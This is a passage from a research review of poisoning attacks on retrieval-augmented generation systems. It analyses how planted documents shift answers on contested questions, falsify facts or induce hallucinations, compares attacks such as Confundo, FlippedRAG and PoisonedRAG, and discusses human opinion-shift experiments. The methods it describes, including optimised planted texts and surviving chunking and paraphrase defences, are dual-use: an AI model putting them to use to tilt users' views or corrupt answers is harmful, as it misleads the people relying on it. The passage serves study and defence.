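The average stance variation after this attack was 0.48 to 0.50 on the two-point scale. But an unpoisoned system already varied by about 0.24 between runs, so about half of the measured variation was ordinary. The remaining 0.25 or so equals one answer in four moving by one step, such as from opposing to neutral. Because the measure doesn't record direction, it can't be used alone to confirm that the extra movement was towards the attacker's side, though the change in the retrieved documents makes that likely.

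PoisonedRAG did much worse here, with a net effect of 0.09 to 0.14. In this adaptation, it matched each document to the wording of one randomly chosen question, which helps little when users ask 40 different ones. Starting from the least relevant documents also made the task hard for Topic-FlipRAG. In a separate test, editing the five most relevant documents instead raised its net effect from 0.37 to 0.44.

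### How far true documents move the answers

Both promotion attacks add text meant to influence the retriever. Yang and colleagues left out such text and tested whether a larger number of honest arguments for one side would be enough to tilt answers. They wrote 210 questions, five on each of 42 contested topics, and used a language model to write 588 short documents, half for and half against. Two people checked 252 of the documents. After reviewing the doubtful cases, they judged that all 252 were clearly one-sided and that the supplied sources supported all their checkable claims.

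The sources were passages from ProCon, and the corpus already contained ProCon documents for both sides. The planted documents offered little that the system could not have found before, so the attack seems to have worked mostly by repeating arguments.

The researchers planted two, four, five or seven documents per topic, always on one side, and express the dose as a share of the ProCon documents on that topic:

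$$r_t=\frac{n}{N_t+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of planted documents and $N_t$ is the number of ProCon documents the topic had before. Adding seven documents to a topic with 30 would give a share of 7/37, or 18.9%, which is also the average at the highest dose. This is a share of the topic's documents, not of the whole corpus. The corpus had about 52,000 documents, so the 294 planted at the highest dose made up less than 0.6% of it.

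The stance scores below used Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from testing only these topics.

| Average poisoning share | Planted documents support | Planted documents oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4% | +0.115 [0.014, 0.215] | −0.129 [−0.234, −0.019] |
| 11.9% | +0.230 [0.124, 0.335] | −0.197 [−0.301, −0.086] |
| 14.4% | +0.297 [0.187, 0.409] | −0.234 [−0.343, −0.119] |
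| 18.9% | +0.373 [0.260, 0.483] | −0.325 [−0.429, −0.215] |

The scores move in the intended direction at every dose, and larger doses move them further. None of the eight intervals includes zero, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that even the smallest dose has a detectable effect.

The unpoisoned system's score of +0.043, or nine more supporting answers than opposing ones, is a better baseline than zero. It lies inside the interval for the smallest supporting dose, so those results are compatible with no effect. The smallest opposing dose clearly moved the score away from the baseline. At the highest dose, the effect is clear in both directions: the balance went from 9 more supporting answers to 78 more, or to 68 more opposing ones. The rise from 9 to 78 needs about 35 complete reversals, 69 answers moving by one step, or a mixture of the two.

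Planted documents made up a larger share of the prompt's evidence than of the corpus. When they were 18.9% of the corpus, the five documents that reached the generator included an average of 1.7 planted ones if these supported the proposal and 1.4 if they opposed it, or roughly 35% and 28% of the evidence. Planted text was still a minority of what the generator read, whereas it made up 96% in the main PoisonedRAG experiment on Natural Questions.

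The researchers repeated the highest dose with four other generators, keeping the questions and the retrieved documents the same:

| Generator | Planted documents support | Planted documents oppose | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 [0.357, 0.614] | −0.314 [−0.435, −0.191] | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 [0.238, 0.505] | −0.424 [−0.514, −0.328] | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 [0.321, 0.543] | −0.353 [−0.454, −0.252] | 0.79 |
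| Claude Opus 4.8 (main test) | +0.373 [0.260, 0.483] | −0.325 [−0.429, −0.215] | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 [0.204, 0.426] | −0.095 [−0.188, 0.000] | 0.41 |

Yang and colleagues don't give unpoisoned scores for the four additional models, so we can't tell how far poisoning moved each one. The last column gives the distance between the two poisoned scores, which can be compared across models without an unpoisoned score. By that measure, Gemma was the least affected, and the other four were fairly similar. The score excludes refused or blocked answers, and Gemma had the most of these, 18 out of 210 in the supporting condition.

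Parts of the test may have made the systems' answers easier to tilt. The instructions told the generator to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse or say that the evidence was thin. Answers might shift less in a product that lets the model add arguments from its training. GPT-5 mini labeled the answers. In a check, it agreed with the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, but all 50 came from an unpoisoned system. The planted documents were all in English and between 45 and 82 words long, and a single retriever selected them.

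### From the passages to the answer

Wu and Saxena looked more closely at how a lean in the retrieved text carries into the answer. They took 452 controversial questions from a dataset called Wiki-Balance, whose corpus consists of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, and planted 1, 5 or 10 passages on one side of each question. The system passed five passages to the generator. For every question they computed two changes in polarization score, one for the average of the retrieved passages and one for the answer:

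$$B_{\text{retrieval}}=\overline{\mathrm{PS}}_{\text{attacked}}-\overline{\mathrm{PS}}_{\text{clean}},\qquad B_{\text{response}}=\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{attacked}})-\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{clean}})$$

The bars denote averages over the retrieved passages, and $a$ is the answer.

The two changes correlated strongly across questions in all three generators tested: Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. The answers shifted by similar amounts in each, so the largest model was not clearly more resistant. Without an attack, the answers scored close to the passages. This suggests that the models mostly adopted the passages' lean and added little of their own, much as the models in the previous section adopted false statements from a document.

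The generator was instructed to weigh the evidence critically, and Wu and Saxena conclude that such instructions don't prevent the bias. But it was also instructed to reach its own conclusion rather than merely summarise the passages. A model given this task has to take a side, and five passages favouring one side make the choice easy. The experiment doesn't show how far a system's answers would shift if it were instructed to lay out the competing views instead.

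The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the attack selects passages by their polarization score and the researchers evaluate the answers with the same kind of score. An answer that borrowed wording from a planted passage might get a different score without changing its verdict. This is less worrying given that Yang and colleagues found shifts with a judge that reads the answer and labels its position.

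The two studies also differ in how much of the evidence the attacker controlled. As Wu and Saxena increased the number of planted passages from one to ten, the undefended system lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant clean passages it would otherwise have retrieved. At the top of that range, the generator received almost nothing but planted passages. The smaller amounts planted in the other study are better evidence that an attacker can tilt an answer without displacing the opposing evidence.

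### Why open questions shift more

Wu and Saxena ran the same attack on two other datasets with narrower questions. One was HotpotQA, the set of factual questions used in the falsification studies. ChatGPT had first rewritten some of these as open-ended questions. For example, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality became one about how their backgrounds shaped their films. The other, Reddit-Dialogues, consists of online conversations that the system has to continue.

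The answers shifted most on Wiki-Balance, where 86% to 88% of the planted passages were both more relevant than the clean passages and clearly one-sided. The figure was 72% to 76% for HotpotQA and 44% to 50% for Reddit-Dialogues, which helps explain the larger shift on Wiki-Balance. Many of the passages that failed on these other two datasets ranked well but didn't lean far enough to one side.

If the passages have to be true, an attacker has more material to choose from on an open question than on a nearly closed one. A writer can choose among many accurate points for and against a carbon tax, but there are few accurate ways to disagree about where somebody was born. An attacker who wants to change the answer to a nearly closed question soon runs out of true material and has to invent some, and then the attack becomes factual falsification.

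The comparison with Reddit-Dialogues is harder to interpret than the one with HotpotQA. The researchers planted the same number of passages in each dataset, but a typical Reddit question had about five times as many clean passages competing with them. The shift may therefore be smaller partly because planted passages made up a smaller share of the total.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which questions are open. Wu and Saxena name vaccine safety as a genuinely contested question and the efficacy of well-established medical treatments as a matter of strong consensus. A widely used vaccine fits both descriptions. Expert consensus limits what an attacker can truthfully claim about it, but the attacker could still mislead readers by collecting accurate statements about rare side effects and some doctors' worries while leaving out how rare the effects are.

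### Do the readers change their minds?

A shift in a system's answers matters more if it changes what people think. In an earlier experiment, Chen, Liu and Liu, also at Wuhan University, asked participants to rate a topic after seeing either normal or manipulated search results, and the manipulation influenced their views. The two promotion studies applied the same idea to RAG.

Each experiment had 54 participants in two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering service with a clean corpus, and the other used the same service after the attack, without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Both groups then rated their opinions on a seven-point scale, where 7 is the strongest support. Gong and colleagues, whose participants were college students, report results from 0 to 1, which are converted here to the seven-point scale.

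| Topic | Attacker's side | Clean group | Poisoned group | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 | Chen and colleagues |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | Chen and colleagues |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | Chen and colleagues |
| Becoming vegetarian | For | 3.7 | 4.7 | Gong and colleagues |
| Colonising space | Against | 5.6 | 4.5 | Gong and colleagues |

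In all five cases the poisoned group was closer to the attacker's side, by 0.7 to 2 points, which is large for a short session with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues found all three of their differences statistically significant, though the one for genetically modified organisms only barely, with a p-value of about 0.04 when calculated from the reported averages and spreads. The other study, in which students went through three rounds of questions per topic, reports no significance test.

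Neither study reports what participants thought beforehand. If one group of 27 started with more opponents of assisted dying, their prior views would be mistaken for an effect of the attack. Opinions on that topic varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.85 in the clean group), so the groups could have differed considerably by chance, though a gap of two points is hard to explain this way alone. Ratings before and after the session would have separated prior views from the attack's effect.

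Participants also gave their ratings right after using the service, so the studies don't show whether the effect lasted a week or would have persisted after a conversation with someone who disagreed. The two studies come from overlapping teams and use nearly the same design, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Together they are reasonable evidence that a one-sided answer can change opinions in the short term, but they are too small to show by how much.

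### Is there a neutral answer to depart from?

One objection to this line of research is that contested questions have no neutral answer. If people can't agree on what an unbiased reply about abortion would be, calling one reply biased and another clean seems arbitrary. The unpoisoned corpus has a slant too, which depends on who wrote the documents and which ones the operator collected.

Wu and Saxena reply that their definition doesn't need a neutral point. It compares the answers before and after the attack, and counts any shift that an outsider covertly causes, whether towards the middle or away from it. They add that the lack of an agreed answer makes the threat worse, because an automated fact-checker has nothing to enforce.

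Their own HPV vaccine example shows why the choice of reference point matters. The clean answer describes the vaccine's safety record as established by extensive trials. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine generally safe but emphasizes some experts' concerns about long-term effects. If bias is measured as distance from zero on a for-and-against scale, the manipulated answer looks better because it is more balanced. Comparing it with the clean answer instead shows the shift that the attack caused.

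Yang and colleagues' stance score uses zero as its reference. This makes little practical difference for their questions, because the unpoisoned system already scored close to zero and they score only questions where evidence supports several positions. For questions where the evidence strongly favours one side, a score near zero would be a reason for concern.

Measures of change also count honest changes. A new clinical trial or a well-argued article could shift the retrieved passages and the answer exactly as much as a planted one. Wu and Saxena exclude such cases by requiring the shift to be covert and unauthorised, but these are facts about the people who wrote the documents. No score computed from the text can establish them, and they are not always clear. A campaign group that publishes twenty accurate articles on its own website, under its own name, needs nobody's permission and hides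 nothing, yet it may tilt a system's answers just as an attacker would.

The reply also holds only if somebody has the earlier answer. Researchers have it because they run the system with and without the planted documents. An operator whose corpus grows every day usually has only the current version. Even with a saved copy, the operator would have to ask each question several times to distinguish a real shift from the ordinary variation that Gong and colleagues measured.

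## What does it mean to induce a hallucination through retrieved text?

A RAG system that repeats a planted falsehood has hallucinated if we compare its answer with the facts, but not if we compare it with the retrieved documents. Papers on attacks that induce hallucinations use different standards, so a high success rate may show that the generator made something up, or only that it repeated what it was given.

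### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved text, and factual if it agrees with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an early version of this distinction for automatic summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source article, even if that part was true. For example, one model summarised an article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which the article didn't mention. They called this a factual hallucination because the year was right. But in their test on 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the information that models added from outside the article was wrong.

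Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give an example closer to RAG. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They call this a hallucination, although it is true, because it contradicts the document. Their example extends to all four combinations:

| | Factual | Not factual |
| --- | --- | --- |
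| **Faithful** | The document gives Paris and the answer is Paris | The document gives Mars and the answer is Mars |
| **Unfaithful** | The document gives Mars and the answer is Paris | The document gives Paris and the answer is Cape Town |

A successful falsification attack normally produces an answer that belongs in the top right cell. If the generator resists the attack by using its training, its answer belongs in the bottom left cell. Most operators would welcome that answer, but it would count as an error under a strict test of faithfulness.

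Real systems retrieve several passages, which makes faithfulness harder to define. If one passage gives Mars and two give Paris, either answer agrees with some of the text and contradicts the rest. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but they offer no such rule for contradictory input documents. They advise developers to decide whether following instructions or being factual matters more in their application.

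### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define the terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source, as when a summary described a candidate for mayor as a former mayor. They call it extrinsic if it adds information that the source does not contain.

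Bang and colleagues changed the definitions to suit language models, which often answer without any source document. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input text or lacks support in it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. A description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop is an extrinsic hallucination, while an outdated answer that is consistent with the training data does not count as a hallucination.

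Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, use the terms almost the other way round. They call hallucinations intrinsic when they come from the model's own knowledge and extrinsic when they lack grounding in the retrieved text. This difference affects how people label the same data. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the parts that the source text contradicted or did not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classes it as a test of intrinsic hallucination, while Kovács and Recski call hallucinations in RAG extrinsic.

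A larger disagreement is whether a factual error counts as a hallucination when the source contains the same error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so repeating a planted falsehood would not count. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations, and the repeated falsehood would be a factuality hallucination. Bang and colleagues object to this broader usage because hallucination and factual error need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but that doesn't add to its knowledge.

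### What attackers call hallucination

Security papers mostly follow the broader usage. In *CtrlRAG*, Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) name "hallucination amplification" as one of their attack's two goals and define it as making the system give incorrect and misleading responses. Their experiments test a narrower goal. They chose a wrong answer to each question in advance and counted a success only if the response matched it, first by text comparison and then as judged by a language model. This is the same test used for factual falsification, and they used PoisonedRAG, unmodified, as a baseline.

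The attacker in this study can query the system and see which passages it used. The tests used five planted documents per question and 50 questions per dataset. Across five commercial models, the attack succeeded 88% to 92% of the time on MS-MARCO, 68% to 90% on HotpotQA and 48% to 90% on Natural Questions. The lowest rate was for Claude 3.5, which could give the right answer even when every retrieved passage was malicious. Under the strict definition, those right answers count as hallucinations because nothing in the retrieved text supports them, while the answers produced by successful attacks count as faithful.

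The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), uses the same phrase for unsupported or false claims that a generator makes more confidently because misleading evidence looks authoritative. They list over-reliance on retrieved content as one cause, but under the strict definition, relying on that content makes an answer faithful.

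*The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a system less accurate in general, rather than to produce particular answers to particular questions. The attacker publishes many documents that scramble the relations in real ones, for example by turning a project's pioneer into its opponent. In offline tests with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with the retriever Contriever, but only by about 2% to 4% with the other retrievers. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and 2% to 5% with the rest.

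The researchers also tried the attack on ChatGPT and Perplexity, using questions about invented people and rare species that both systems had first answered correctly. For the invented people, nearly every response drew on the planted documents, and accuracy fell from 100% to 5% in ChatGPT and 35% in Perplexity. For the rare species, ChatGPT retrieved planted documents in 20% of cases and Perplexity in 40%, and accuracy fell to 85% in both. Accuracy is a slightly odd measure of factuality for the invented people because there are no facts about them, only the profiles that the researchers had written first.

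A loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the generator followed the planted text or made up something else. The two Perplexity responses that Choi and colleagues print both look faithful to the retrieved text. In one, the system repeated a planted claim that a fictional architect had obstructed a project that he had pioneered in the original fiction. In the other, it correctly reported that its sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout. The prompt had asked the system to explain contradictions, so an operator might consider the second response a success.

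### Confundo's experiment and its missing detail

Hu and colleagues come closer to testing hallucination in the strict sense, because they count an attack as successful only if the response lacks the right answer and a detector flags the response. They used RAGTruth, whose 18,000 annotated responses cover question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. They planted one short text per question.

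Poisoning raised the share of responses that met this test from 6% to 98% with Qwen3-8B as the generator, and from 2% to 95% with Llama3-8B. Hu and colleagues report that poisoning was up to 1.78 times as effective as two earlier attacks, OoD and BEAST, which manipulate a prompt.

The detector was LettuceDetect, the model built by Kovács and Recski. It takes passages, a question and an answer together, and estimates for each token of the answer the probability that the passages fail to support it. The same answer can therefore pass or fail depending on which passages come with it. Hu and colleagues don't state whether they gave the detector the clean passages or those that the poisoned system had retrieved. An ideal detector would respond as follows:

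| Passages given to the detector | Answer repeats the planted falsehood | Answer makes a claim found in no passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean passages only | Flagged | Flagged |
| Passages retrieved after poisoning | Not flagged | Flagged |

If the detector was given the clean passages, the 98% includes every response that faithfully repeated the planted text, and the experiment mostly measures how often poisoning replaces a correct answer. If it was given the poisoned passages, the finding is much stranger, because the generators would have departed almost every time from all the text they were given, including the planted text.

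The first possibility seems more likely. The planted texts were confident false statements, so a generator had a wrong answer to repeat. When training the model that wrote these texts, Hu and colleagues rewarded responses that shared little wording with the right answer, not responses that lacked support in the retrieved passages. Generators also usually repeat the claims in a fluent false document, as Jeripity Venkata found with far stronger models than these. This evidence does not establish what the detector received, but it would be surprising if this training had produced unfaithful answers in nearly every case.

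The detector's errors add some uncertainty. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, its precision was 65.9% and its recall 75.0%, so human annotators judged about a third of the answers it flagged to be sound, and it missed a quarter of the hallucinated ones. Errors of this kind can't explain a rise from 6% to 98%, since the same detector scored both conditions. But Kovács and Recski measured these error rates on language models' ordinary mistakes, and the detector's accuracy on poisoned text could be quite different.

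The other half of the test may add little. A question about how to fold a quilt has no short answer to look for in a response, so the result for questions like this probably depends on the detector alone.

The ambiguity would be easy to resolve by running the detector twice on each response, once with the clean passages and once with the retrieved ones. Responses that it flagged only with the clean passages would mostly be repeated falsehoods. Those it flagged both times would be candidates for hallucination in the strict sense.

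### Rewording the question

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, keep the retrieved text fixed and search automatically for a rewording of the question that preserves its meaning but makes the generator's answer unfaithful. "Intrinsic" here has the meaning Bang and colleagues gave it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges each answer against the retrieved text, with instructions to ignore outside knowledge. It also checks that the two versions of the question mean the same. The attack success rate covers only questions that the generator first answered faithfully:

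$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{q:\ J(q)=1,\ J(q')=0,\ S(q,q')=1\}}{\#\{q:\ J(q)=1\}}$$

Here $q'$ is the reworded question, $J$ is 1 if the answer is faithful and 0 if not, and $S$ is 1 if the two questions are equivalent.

The researchers tested five open and five commercial models on three datasets. These are the shares of faithful answers from the commercial models, using the search method that usually worked better on them:

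| Dataset | Retrieved text | All five models, before | All five models, after | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANAH-v2 | Short texts on varied topics | 100% | 60–90% | 100% → 76% |
| FailSafeQA | Long financial documents | 94–100% | 46–84% | 94% → 72% |
| FaithEval | Deliberately false texts | 72–92% | 22–48% | 72% → 22% |

In one case, MiniMax M2.1 was given a set of passages and correctly named the fault that scientists first suspected of causing a 2017 earthquake in South Korea. When it was given the same passages but asked for the leading theory of what triggered the earthquake, it replied that they didn't contain an answer.

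The largest falls were on FaithEval, but they are also the hardest to interpret. FaithEval's texts are deliberately false, so a generator can fail the test by giving a true answer. One text describes a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After the question was reworded, MiniMax M2.1 correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer, and the attack counted as a success. The reworded question also asked for a modern biological classification, which arguably made it a different question. Human annotators agreed well with the judge about hallucination (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 and 0.86 for the two annotators) but less well about whether the questions were equivalent (0.68 and 0.64).

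The other two datasets are better evidence of a weakness in the generator, because their texts were not false by design, but many of the failures did not involve made-up content. A language model sorted the commercial models' failures into types that could overlap. Faulty reasoning appeared in 29% to 36% of them, refusal or hedging in about 23%, and unsupported or fabricated content in only 11% to 20%. On the open models, refusal or hedging appeared in 33% to 56% of failures, partly because several search methods aimed directly at a refusal. Bang and colleagues treat refusal as a way of avoiding hallucination, so they would presumably not count these refusals as hallucinations.

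The rates come from a search for the worst wording, so ordinary users would encounter such failures less often. The samples are also small. The paper reports using 100 examples per dataset, but every faithfulness rate for the commercial models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests those models were tested on 50. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between model size and vulnerability, but they tested mainly small models without extended reasoning and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

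Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a generator can misread, or fail to use, sound evidence in its prompt. The planted document in a poisoning attack may therefore not be the only cause of a bad answer. Hu and colleagues' unpoisoned rates of 6% and 2% partly account for this, but they apply to one wording of each question.

### A separate objective, or falsification without a target?

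Hallucination induction can be read as falsification that doesn't require a particular wrong answer. This reading fits the attacks by Hu and colleagues, who plant false statements and train for distance from the right answer, and by Choi and colleagues, who plant scrambled facts and measure the loss of accuracy. Tran and colleagues' category of untargeted accuracy attacks already covers both. It also makes little difference to a user who receives a wrong answer whether the error began in a document or in the generator.

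The argument for treating induced hallucination as a separate objective is that the false content comes from the generator rather than the planted text. An attacker might plant text that contains no false claims but is so incomplete, irrelevant or confusing that the generator fills the gap with a false claim of its own. Fact-checking the corpus would not reveal that falsehood, but checking the answer against the retrieved text might. The latter check would miss a planted falsehood that the generator had repeated faithfully. If the two attacks need different defences, that is a practical reason to distinguish them.

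That second kind of attack is coherent, and the fragility that Sharma and colleagues found makes it plausible. But they found that fragility by changing questions, and none of the three poisoning studies isolates this kind of attack. Sui and colleagues measure targeted falsification, Choi and colleagues measure errors of any origin, and we can't attribute Hu and colleagues' result to the generator without knowing what the detector received. On this evidence, the hallucinations that researchers have induced with planted documents are best regarded as untargeted falsification.

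## Which of the three aims is hardest to achieve?

The hardest of the three aims is probably making a system switch sides on a contested question, and the easiest is probably making it give a wrong answer, no matter which. The evidence for this ranking is indirect. Confundo (Hu and colleagues) comes closest to a direct comparison because it uses one method for all three aims, but it tests each aim on different questions and scores the answers differently.

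### One method, three aims

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to write the planted texts. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about the target system, so they trained the model against surrogates: three publicly available retrievers and another small language model acting as the generator. They rewarded the model when the surrogate retrievers ranked its text highly and when the text had the desired effect on the surrogate generator's answer. They also rewarded fluent writing and text that kept working after someone reworded the question or cut the text in two. Only the definition of the desired effect changed between aims.

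The planted texts were at most 40 tokens long, and the attacker planted one per question. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the results were:

| Aim | Questions | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual falsification | Harry Potter stories | The target answer appears in the response | 88% |
| Opinion bias | ProCon topics | A classifier labels the response negative in tone | 60% |
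| Hallucination induction | RAGTruth | The right answer is absent and a detector flags the response | 98% |

Confundo's lead over earlier attacks was much larger for opinions than for facts. On the Harry Potter questions, with Llama3-8B as the generator, Confundo again succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the next best method. On the ProCon questions, 6% of the unpoisoned system's answers were negative. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, both designed to shift opinions, raised this to at most 10%.

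AuthChain's 54% is far below the rates its designers reported, but within the range Zhurekbay and colleagues found when they re-ran the attack on GPT-4o. Confundo's 88% also comes from its designers, and no independent re-run is available for comparison. The target system in the main tests also used one of the three retrievers Confundo had trained against. This probably didn't matter much, because other kinds of retriever, including one based on word counts, also selected the planted texts nearly every time.

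### How the factual attack held up

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated how effective their attacks were by indexing each planted text whole and asking exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. Hu and colleagues varied both conditions.

Confundo had the highest success rate at every chunk size tested. Its texts averaged 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain, so chunking was less likely to split them. Larger chunks slightly reduced Confundo's success, presumably because a short text makes up less of a larger chunk, but they helped some of the other attacks. When users reworded the questions, Confundo's success fell by 7%, and that of the other attacks fell by a further 40% to 50%. Without the part of its training aimed at rewording and chunking, Confundo's success rate dropped from 88% to 62% with Qwen3-8B and 59% with Llama3-8B.

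Replacing the generator made little difference. Success rates ranged from 86% to 92% across models including a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the surrogate generator was a tiny Qwen model.

Two common countermeasures, reranking and paraphrasing, helped only modestly. With a reranker, Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time and AuthChain 55%. In paraphrasing, the system rewords text before using it. With Llama3-8B, rewording the question reduced Confundo's success rate to 81%, rewording the retrieved chunks to 76%, and rewording both to 73%. With Qwen3-8B, paraphrasing reduced it only to 83%.

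These tests all concerned the factual aim, and their results may not apply to the other two. On a contested topic, rewording a question can favour one side's documents. A user who asks about the dangers of nuclear power will probably retrieve different arguments from one who asks whether to build more of it. A planted text that ranks well for one question may rank poorly for the other, and a text on the side the question favours may add little to what the system would have found anyway.

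### Why 88, 60 and 98 do not form a ranking

The generator's training data covers some of the questions better than others. One of the Harry Potter questions asks which house "is now" in possession of the ball in a Quidditch match. The generator can't answer that from training alone without being told which moment in which match is meant, so a planted answer doesn't have to override a firm existing one. By contrast, a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about abortion and the minimum wage.

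The baselines also differ. An unpoisoned system would rarely give one particular wrong answer, so the attack presumably accounts for nearly all of the 88%. For opinions, 6% of responses were already negative before the attack, so the increase was 54 percentage points.

The success tests are the largest obstacle. A search for the target answer can count a response as a success even if it mentions the falsehood only to reject it, or doesn't decide between answers. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that says OpenAI's CEO is either Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Under the paper's rules, the attacker promoting Musk and the attacker promoting Zuckerberg both succeed. A search can also miss responses that express the target answer in different words. *InceptionRAG* (2026) addresses this by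 also searching for paraphrases, but that doesn't exclude responses that reject the target answer.

To measure these errors, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had people assess the responses to seven attacks. On Natural Questions, the automatic and human counts differed by 0 to 6 percentage points. The automatic count was usually too low. For one version of PoisonedRAG, it was 76%, while the human count was 82%. In the original PoisonedRAG study, the automatic count was too high in most cases.

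Errors of this size could not explain Confundo's 34-point lead over AuthChain. But Confundo may be a special case, because its training used the same string search as a reward. A model trained this way might learn to get the target answer into responses whether or not they endorse it. Reading a sample of the responses would show whether that happened.

The tone test for opinions is much less reliable. Take the question "Should the death penalty be abolished?" An answer in favour might focus on wrongful executions and an answer against on murdered children. A sentiment classifier could label both negative, although they take opposite sides. A calm, factual answer could firmly support one side and be labelled neutral. The 60% is therefore evidence that Confundo made the system sound more negative, but it doesn't measure how many answers changed sides.

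A single success rate can also hide answers that move in opposite directions. In the FlippedRAG experiments, Chen and colleagues found that some answers moved away from the attacker's side, which they attribute partly to random variation. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that a defence can similarly prevent the target answer in some responses without reducing the overall share that contain it.

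### Did the earlier opinion attacks really fail?

FlippedRAG performed very differently in two similar tests, both of which used ProCon topics, three passages and Llama 3 8B. Its designers moved 53% of answers towards the attacker's side, but Hu and colleagues found almost no effect with Qwen3-8B and report the same trend for Llama3-8B. They suggest that the texts from earlier attacks such as FlippedRAG may not have been retrieved, or may have had little influence when they were.

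A system that stores text in chunks of 128 tokens may separate the text that FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG add to a document from the document's own argument, so the retriever selects a chunk with little argument in it. The number of documents also matters. Chen and colleagues modified enough documents per topic to fill all three places in the prompt, whereas Confundo plants one text per question. If Hu and colleagues held the earlier attacks to the same limit, those attacks could supply at most a third of the evidence in most cases.

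The measures would have produced different results even for identical answers. FlippedRAG counted a move from support to neutrality as a success, but such a move gives a sentiment classifier no basis for labelling the answer negative. Confundo also had an advantage on this test, because its reward for the opinion aim came from another sentiment classifier. The earlier attacks were designed to change which side an answer took, and their design did not favour negative wording.

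The steady shifts that Yang and colleagues found in five recent generators are therefore compatible with Confundo's results. Yang and colleagues planted several documents per topic, measured position instead of tone, and kept the documents short enough that even a system with 128-token chunks would usually store each one whole. The weak results for FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are therefore evidence that attacks that edit long documents are fragile, but poor evidence that opinions are hard to shift.

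### What each aim demands

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that published attacks differ in their objective, in what the attacker knows and in how many documents the attacker may plant. Comparing success rates across papers therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Still, some conclusions about the aims follow from their definitions, and a few experiments isolate one demand at a time.

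The aims differ in how precisely they specify the output. Suppose a question has the right answer $A$ and the attacker wants the wrong answer $R$. Every response that gives $R$ instead of $A$ also fails to give $A$, so for the same attack on the same system

$$P(\text{response gives } R \text{ instead of } A)\ \le\ P(\text{response does not give } A)$$

Hallucination induction, in the loose sense of suppressing the correct answer, can't be harder than falsification, which also requires the model to give the attacker's chosen false answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports correct answers and target answers separately, so the difference can be estimated. In its test of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, 62% of answers matched the target and 27% were correct. The same planted texts would therefore have achieved the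 looser aim about 73% of the time, though some of those extra failures would have happened without any attack.

In a more extreme case, Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on the homepage of an invented academic. They suggest that website owners could use it to discourage companies from copying their pages into RAG systems. A system could correctly answer 40 questions about the person before the planted text was added, and only 2 afterwards. The generator had no prior information about the person, and any wrong answer or refusal served the purpose.

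This argument doesn't apply to hallucination in the strict sense, which excludes falsehoods the generator repeats from retrieved text. Generators follow retrieved text so readily that inducing strict hallucination might be the hardest of the three aims.

Many different answers would satisfy an attacker who wants to bias opinions, as long as they take the attacker's side. The difficulty is that the generator can avoid taking a side. When asked whether to ban something, it can report both arguments and leave the matter open, whereas when asked for a date, it usually has to choose between two conflicting documents. Hu and colleagues say developers train models to give balanced answers to questions of opinion. One contrary document in the prompt may be enough to produce such an answer, in which case the attacker has to displace or outnumber that document.

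A factual attack can often succeed with one document, while opinion attacks become more effective with each additional document. But opinion attacks can require fewer documents per question. Yang and colleagues used at most 294 documents to influence 210 questions, or 1.4 per question. Gong and colleagues edited five documents to influence up to 40 questions on a topic. The standard version of PoisonedRAG needs five documents for a single question, and a document that gives a false date for one event is of little use for any other question.

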